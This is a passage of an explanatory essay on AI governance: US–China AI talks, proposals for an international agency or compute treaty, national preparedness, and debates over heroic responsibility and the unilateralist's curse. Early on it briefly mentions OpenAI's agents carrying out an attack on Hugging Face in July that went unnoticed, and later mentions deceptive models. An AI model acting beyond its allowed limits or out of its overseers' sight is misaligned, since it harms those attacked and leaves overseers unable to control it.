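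Talks between the United States and China matter more, because those two governments could restrain most of the leading developers. They first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023 and met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Two years later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They formally established it in September 2026. Both governments said its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

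They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. It resembles the 1963 hotline, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding but limited no weapons. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on governments hearing about incidents in time, and in July OpenAI itself was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

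The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

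Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement is equivalent to level 2, but with governments making the promise instead of companies, and it covers how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. So far the two countries have agreed only on steps that don't require either to give up an advantage.

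Campaigners want much more. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the UN panel, presented an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The UN and US–China arrangements contain no such agreement. In October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Such campaigns can press governments but have no powers of their own.

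### An agency like the atomic one

The idea of an international AI agency appeals to people with very different fears. Even Gary Marcus, who dismisses fears of extinction, called for one in 2023. Such an agency could inspect AI projects and report on them, like the IAEA, or it could run the most dangerous projects itself and forbid anyone else to do so, like the agency in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the second idea in 2024.

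The main objection to the inspection model is that it would leave out the countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. The most dangerous AI systems are likely to appear first in the United States or China, and an AI agency with the same exemption could not require either country to accept inspections.

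The ownership model would avoid this by taking over the leading projects, but their governments would have to hand them over. That was a lot to ask in 1946, even though the US government owned its whole atomic programme. Today private investors own most of the leading AI companies. China is also forming its own partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026), so the world could end up with two rival AI organisations instead of one authority.

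### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Other proposals would forbid the most dangerous work. The 2023 draft treaty would ban using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and it builds on a proposal for an international body to oversee the ban. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could look for these without judging what a developer intends, which was also the attraction of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

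A fixed limit would soon become too loose. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example of how quickly such thresholds become outdated. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. A treaty body would need the power to lower its limit regularly, and governments would have to accept decisions made after they signed.

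The political objection is stronger. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI has "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries if only democracies stopped. A treaty that bound both groups would address the second problem, but they would first have to agree on its terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A halt at today's level could look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to Stalin, especially while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

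Supporters can reply that governments are more willing to give up a weapon nobody has yet than one they already own. Nobody has superintelligence, so no country would have to disarm first. Both governments would still have to believe that superintelligence would be more dangerous than useful, even to the country that built it.

### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock would rather build up national governments. Under their proposal, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take. They think that some government oversight is inevitable because such AI would have military uses, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

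Developers would report safety information to a federal office, and the law would protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers. Governments would hire many more experts, test models, and help companies protect their models from theft. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They argue that the stakes justify spending on a measure even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted.

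The case for preparing early is that a competent regulator takes time to build. Let *W* be the time between clear evidence of danger and irreversible harm, *B* the time needed to build the regulator, and *A* the time it needs to act. A government that waits for clear evidence before building can succeed only if *W* is greater than *B* + *A*, while one that has already prepared needs only *W* greater than *A*. If building takes three years, acting takes six months and clear evidence comes a year before the harm, only the prepared government can act in time.

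The main objection to the plan is that both governments fail if the warning comes only three months ahead. The UN panel's remark about evidence arriving too late applies here. A prepared government may also choose not to act. The Trump administration already had ways to coerce AI companies when it settled for a voluntary accord. A well-prepared American regulator would still have no authority in China, though Winter and Bullock reasonably suggest that any international cooperation has to start with secure ways of sharing information. They add that people who want a treaty should support these measures too, since the measures don't rule one out.

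### The danger of a world authority

An authority powerful enough to stop any country from building superintelligence could use that power for many other purposes. People under an abusive national government can sometimes flee abroad or get help from its rivals, but an abusive world authority would leave them neither option. If it also controlled the only superintelligence, it might become impossible to remove from power. A country or faction could also take control of the authority, as the Soviet Union feared the United States would do with the one Baruch proposed.

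Winter and Bullock take a similar danger seriously within a single country. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, although a government would need them in a sudden AI crisis. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the US government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They suggest, as one safeguard, letting governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would do less to restrain a world authority that could write its own laws.

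The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants hoped that spreading plants across many countries would limit the danger of seizure. This would work less well for AI, because anyone who gained control of a trained model could copy it in minutes, while an enrichment plant takes years to build. An inspectorate that has no AI of its own and leaves enforcement to its members might be safer. It would have little authority to abuse, but a great power that broke the rules could block its own punishment, which is the weakness Baruch tried to remove.

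## Heroic responsibility: acting as if no one else will

Heroic responsibility is the ethic of holding oneself responsible for an outcome, even when someone else is officially in charge. Someone who accepts it doesn't wait to see whether a government or a world authority will deal with AI. Yudkowsky named the idea in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he serialized online between 2010 and 2015.

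In chapter 75, Hermione wants to protect other girls at school from bullies. Harry tells her that reporting the bullying to Professor McGonagall doesn't finish the job, which is over only when the girls are permanently safe. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* quotes him as saying that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He won't accept as an excuse that she followed the school rules, that someone else was in charge or even that she tried her best.

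Harry makes the modest claim that telling the person in charge doesn't by itself make anyone safe, so Hermione should find out whether it worked. He also makes the harsher claim that any failure is her fault, which is what most critics of the ethic object to. One reader of the novel suggested that Hermione tell McGonagall, watch what happens, and go further if the bullying continues, which requires accepting only the modest claim.

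Harry is also talking about how Hermione should decide what to do, not how other people should assign blame. A court should still convict the bullies who hurt the girls.

### Lifeguards who don't move

The philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine a small child drowning in a shallow pond with nobody else around. A passer-by can save the child but will lose a pair of shoes and be late for work. *Lifeguards*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, adds the child's parents and many lifeguards, none of whom move even when the passer-by screams at them. In this version, the passer-by has never pulled anyone out of the water and might not succeed.

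The essay is about careers. It imagines a student, Alice, who hears that she could work on making AI safe or found an organisation, and replies that more qualified people must already be doing this. Either plan might suit her badly, but the essay criticises her for assuming that somebody better will turn up and so never considering them.

"Someone else is handling it" is a factual claim that Alice could check by asking who that someone is, whether they have the skill and power to succeed, and whether they have started. In July 2026, anyone who assumed that the government was watching OpenAI's tests would have been wrong, since no government detected the attack on Hugging Face.

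If the lifeguards really are standing still and there is time, the passer-by should ask them why before jumping in. *Lifeguards* acknowledges that the child may not be drowning, or that jumping in may make things worse. Readers added that the lifeguards might be exhausted, lack some information or know that the water is full of alligators. One reader expected that people who had left a good project undone would usually just say they had been too busy. Another complained that the essay never mentions training as a lifeguard, a sensible step for anyone who expects more children to fall in.

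Jumping in can also cause the diffusion of responsibility that the passer-by was trying to overcome, because a better swimmer may assume the rescue is under control and not help.

In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, Skyler Crossman proposes two checks for people who like to say that "somebody has to and no one else will". The first is whether somebody really has to. A badly organised book review, for example, can stay that way. The second is whether it's true that nobody else will. Crossman mentions volunteers who let doctors infect them with dysentery for medical research, and thinks others would have come forward if they had refused.

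### How many people are working on it

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's safety researchers soon afterwards, argued that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders supposed. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. About seven of OpenAI's 400 or so employees were on the team trying to align AI systems too capable for people to supervise.

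Aschenbrenner thought the problem was solvable and expected society to react to AI as abruptly as it had to Covid-19. His figure of 100,000 was a rough guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one conference.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most recent count to list organisations individually. It estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. The figures come from team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, with some guesswork to fill the gaps. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for earlier years, and suspected that the true total was 50 to 100 percent higher.

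A newer count covers only the companies. Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

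About 200 of those 373 were at OpenAI, where *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had found only 15 technical safety staff. OpenAI can hardly have hired that many in six months, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Using Olson's figure for the companies would raise the 2025 estimate of technical staff from about 600 to about 900, close to what the sceptical reader suspected.

The field is probably larger now. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice non-profit, cites an estimate that about 2,000 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, though not all of them will stay. But the guide says the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field. A reader of the 2025 count estimated that the number of researchers who make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety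 staff. If growth continued at 35 and 21 percent, the ratio of these researchers to safety researchers would rise by almost three quarters in five years.

So some people are working on the problem, but they are not a large share of the world's talent. We can't tell from either count whether a thousand people are enough, because problems differ in how many people they need. Another reader pointed out that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravity took one, Isaac Newton.

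### What one more person adds

Some tasks need only one volunteer, such as telling a company about a flaw in its software. An extra person makes a difference only if everybody else fails to do it. If *n* other people would each do it with probability *a*, independently of each other, that chance is

(1 − *a*)ⁿ

If each of ten other people independently has a 20 percent chance of acting, the chance that none of them acts is 11 percent. With 50 other people, it is about 1 in 70,000. This calculation makes relying on a crowd look safer than it is, because each person becomes less likely to act as the crowd grows.

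Research needs many contributors, so an extra person is useful even when others are already at work. But people tend to take the most promising projects first, so each newcomer adds less than the one before. A common rule of thumb is that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, which makes the value of one more person inversely proportional to that number. By that rule, someone who joined the field when it had 1,100 people added 36 percent as much as someone who joined when it had 400.

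Other tasks need a minimum number of people. An inspection agency that needs 100 inspectors may achieve little with 50, and adding one more won't change that. People who join early are betting that others will follow.

A reader of *Lifeguards* pointed out that someone who has a new idea is usually not the only person in a position to have it, so others will often think of it soon. Whoever has it first then contributes only the time saved. If a researcher finds a way to catch deceptive models six months before anyone else would have, the world gains six months of using it. That could matter a great deal if a deceptive model appeared during those months, and very little if it appeared ten years later.

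Shortages also differ between jobs. 80,000 Hours describes a policy institute, IAPS, whose three-month fellowship drew thousands of applications. At the same time, the institute was hiring someone to help run the fellowship, and only a few qualified people applied. Someone with the skills for both roles would probably have added more by helping to run the fellowship.

People who bring others into the field can multiply their effect. BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot can claim credit for almost 100 careers. The 10 percent is an assumption, and 80,000 Hours has some interest in the answer because it does similar work. The number of former students working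 in the field is also almost as large as a 2025 count of the whole field, so either that count was much too low or BlueDot uses a broader definition of a job in AI safety.

### A tiny chance of a very large effect

Someone may accept all this and still think one person can't matter. The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of this argument about elections in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). A single vote almost never decides who wins, so a voter gains nothing by studying economics or foreign policy beforehand. False beliefs about them don't hurt the voter either, so people are free to believe whatever feels best, which Caplan calls rational irrationality.

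The same reasoning applies to AI. Most people can't change what happens, so they can safely believe whatever is comforting or makes them look clever to their friends. They can ignore the danger without expecting a rescue. Even an engineer at an AI company may be in this position. If the engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the added risk to the engineer personally is a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and a high salary may seem worth that risk.

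But the other eight billion people face the same added risk. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone equals 80,000 expected deaths. So the argument that one person's effect is negligible works only if you ignore the effect on others.

Voting shows the same difference. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would have made each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the vote was worth $500 to the country but a tiny fraction of a cent to the voter.

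Gelman and his colleagues based their estimate on polls and past elections, but nobody has comparable data on the chance that a letter to a legislator will prevent an AI catastrophe. Without such data, a person can justify almost anything by multiplying an invented probability by eight billion, which was part of Richards and colleagues' complaint about Pascal's wager. A person also may not know whether an act will help or do harm. If a campaign has a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 2 percent of what it would be if it were sure to help.

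Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that each person has a modest effect but the public together could have an enormous one, probably larger than the AI companies'. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but most people don't treat it as a top priority. If they did, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if it wanted to, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need extremely complex and expensive machines.

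If a million campaigners together raised the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point, each would contribute an average of one in 100 million, equivalent to saving 80 lives. This doesn't prove that any one of them made a difference. Most might turn out to have been unnecessary, but nobody could know in advance which ones.

### When everybody is in charge

Organisations divide up duties, which is hard to reconcile with everyone being responsible for everything. A nurse who wrote about heroic responsibility in 2014 described a 600-pound patient with heart failure whose kidneys were also slowly failing. He would normally have been put on a ventilator around the third day, but the doctor delayed because a man in his condition would probably have needed a tracheotomy and six months in hospital. The nurse could see him getting worse but did not have the doctor's training, and an ethic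 that forbids leaving the decision to the doctor would have been little help.

If every nurse argued with every such decision, the hospital would treat fewer patients. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because when everyone is responsible for an error, nobody in particular has to explain it. A software developer made a similar point about new colleagues who want to rewrite everything in another programming language without realizing how much work that would take.

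Defenders of the ethic reply that it forbids this kind of meddling. Someone who takes responsibility for the outcome must count the harm of disrupting a hospital, and will often conclude that it is best to do an ordinary job well. This makes the ethic consistent, but it then relies on people to judge correctly when they know better than the system, and the overconfident new developer is also sure of knowing better.

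Harry's rule is impossible to live by if taken literally. About 1.8 people die every second, and anyone who accepted the rule would be at fault for every one of those deaths. Crossman connects the ethic with the burnout he sees among people who admire it, and a reader of *Lifeguards* had watched people exhaust themselves before they could save anyone. These personal observations can't show that the ethic causes burnout, because people who take on too much may be drawn to it.

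Holly Elmore, in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, gives the most detailed first-person account of the problem. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, used to feel angry with herself for not persuading more people to stop building superintelligence. She came to see this as "a delusion of omnipotence", because she had never controlled everyone's fate. Accepting that was painful, but it let her continue more calmly. She keeps campaigning because she wants to protect people, and no longer treats each day without victory as a personal failure.

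Constant urgency can also lead to worse choices. An organiser at PauseAI US describes volunteers who lose patience with protests, which take years of cooperation to grow. They would rather try for a viral post or video, which one person can make within days but which is much less likely to achieve anything.

The ethic's critics worry most about reckless acts. A person who must get the job done "no matter what" might decide that laws and promises don't count. Destroying things is also easier than improving them, so a few people who pursue bad goals heroically could outweigh many who pursue good ones. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he has repeatedly told people to keep moral rules even when the stakes are extreme. Harry's speech partly supports the defenders, since he says that obeying the school rules isn't enough, not that Hermione may break them. But he also tells her to do "whatever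 it takes", and readers who remember only that phrase will miss the distinction.

### What the founders said

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, has suggested that heroic responsibility, or something like it, helped start the race between AI companies. Each company forces a dangerous technology on the world without consent, and says or believes this is justified because it is trying to save the world. He adds that if Sam Altman thought OpenAI's board was obstructing the company's mission, the ethic would seem to have obliged him to fight when the board dismissed him in November 2023.

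The founders reasoned somewhat like this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI, writing that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In effect, they were saying that somebody had to do it and they didn't trust whoever would otherwise succeed.

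Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company in 2021. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. Dario Amodei has also spoken of a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well pressures its rivals to do the same. In 2023 Musk both signed the open letter calling for a pause and founded xAI.

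There is some evidence of Yudkowsky's own influence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman didn't mention heroic responsibility, and Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI could have had that effect without it.

Other statements fit the ethic less well, because they leave room for somebody else to do the job. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Fortune (2026) reports that in July several of Anthropic's founders signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, which asks for a government's help. They would be unlikely to sign it if they believed that nobody else could be trusted with the problem.

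The founders' motives can't be inferred from what they say either, since someone who mainly wanted money or power would have good reason to say the same things. One of Wei Dai's critics thought that people driven by responsibility turn down money and power, while people driven by ambition change causes when the fashion changes. That test is hard to apply here, because staying with AI for ten years has brought these founders both money and power. Altman's fight with the board can be explained without any special ethic, since most founders would fight to keep their companies.

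Wei Dai's suggestion is therefore plausible as a claim about a way of thinking, but it hasn't been proven for Yudkowsky's idea specifically. The race might have happened anyway, since Google owned DeepMind by 2014 and AI was becoming valuable, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT plainly sped it up.

A founder can be right that their company would be safer than the others and still raise the risk of catastrophe by starting it. Suppose the leading company has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a newcomer would have only a 10 percent chance. If the newcomer enters and wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds 10 points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk becomes 25 percent and the newcomer should have stayed out. With these numbers, entering does good only if it adds less than five points. In their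 public reasoning, the founders said much more about who would win than about how much competition would speed everyone up.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to a more general problem with acting alone. When any one of several actors can take a step by itself, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful steps happen too often.

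Suppose five laboratories have each discovered a method that would let anyone build a dangerous virus, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges this correctly 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

Every laboratory is careful, but the group makes the mistake four times as often as a single laboratory would. With 20 laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 88 percent. If a commercial reward for publishing raised each laboratory's chance of error to 30 percent, at least one laboratory in a group of five would publish 83 percent of the time.

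The laboratories could do much better by voting. At least three of the five would have to be wrong for a majority to approve publication, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent. Requiring everyone to agree would be safer still in this case, but when publication was a good idea, a single mistaken laboratory could block it, which would happen 41 percent of the time.

These figures hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty study, they will make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it.

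Even without a vote, an actor can learn from the others' restraint. Suppose a laboratory initially thinks publication is as likely to be good as bad. It then analyses the question and concludes that it should publish. Since its analyses are right 90 percent of the time, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour. Then it learns that the other four each independently decided against publishing. Each of those judgements shifts the odds by a factor of nine the other way, so they end up at 729 to 1 against publishing.

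But if the other four never considered the question, the laboratory can infer nothing from their silence, and the odds are still 9 to 1 in favour. Likewise, the passer-by has excellent reason to stay out of the water if the lifeguards have seen the alligators, but no reason to if the lifeguards are looking the other way.

A larger group leads to too little action in the volunteer's dilemma and too much under the unilateralist's curse. One person can bring about the outcome in both situations, but the situations differ in who bears the burden of acting and whether the act does good.

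| | Volunteer's dilemma | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the act | Helps everyone | May harm everyone |
| Who pays | Mainly the person who acts | Everyone, if the act was a mistake |
| What goes wrong | Each person waits for another | The most optimistic person goes ahead |
| Example | Reporting a dangerous flaw to the company responsible | Releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download |
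| What helps | Giving one person the job | Consulting the others first |

Heroic responsibility is good advice in the first situation and dangerous in the second. It helps to ask whether others could undo the act if it turned out to be wrong. A false alarm about a flaw wastes an afternoon, but nobody can take back a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Some acts involve both problems. An employee who leaks documents about an unsafe model may lose their career, so too few people speak up, but the documents may also contain details that help someone misuse the model. Reporting to a regulator under legal protection reduces the risk to the employee and keeps those details out of public view.

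### What people conclude from "no one is coming"

People who believe no outside authority will deal with AI in time draw very different conclusions, because the belief alone doesn't imply any particular course of action.

Many people decide to work on the problem themselves. This makes sense if they can find something useful that others are neglecting, which is why the number of researchers and vacancies matters to them. They don't need to think success depends on them alone. Elmore, for example, expects that lots of people will have to do the right thing and that even this may not be enough.

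Others try to create the missing authority. Wei Dai prefers this because boards, courts and divided powers limit the damage one mistaken person can do, and he fears that praising heroes weakens these checks. A good institution also solves the volunteer's dilemma, since it pays somebody to do the job. But somebody has to set it up first, usually without pay or authority, so its founders may need some heroic responsibility.

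Racing to build the technology first requires more assumptions than either of these. The founders had to believe that AI was coming anyway, that they would handle it better than their rivals, and that joining the race wouldn't speed the race up too much. If any of these assumptions is false, the case for racing fails, even if no government ever acts.

However bad the odds of survival seem, giving up is reasonable only for someone who thinks nothing they could do would change them. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not survive AI, and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity" by continuing to improve the odds, however poor. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent counts for about as much dignity as raising it from 33 to 50 percent. This measure may be good for morale, but the larger rise would save about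 17 times as many lives on average. Even the smaller rise, though, would save an average of 80 million people.
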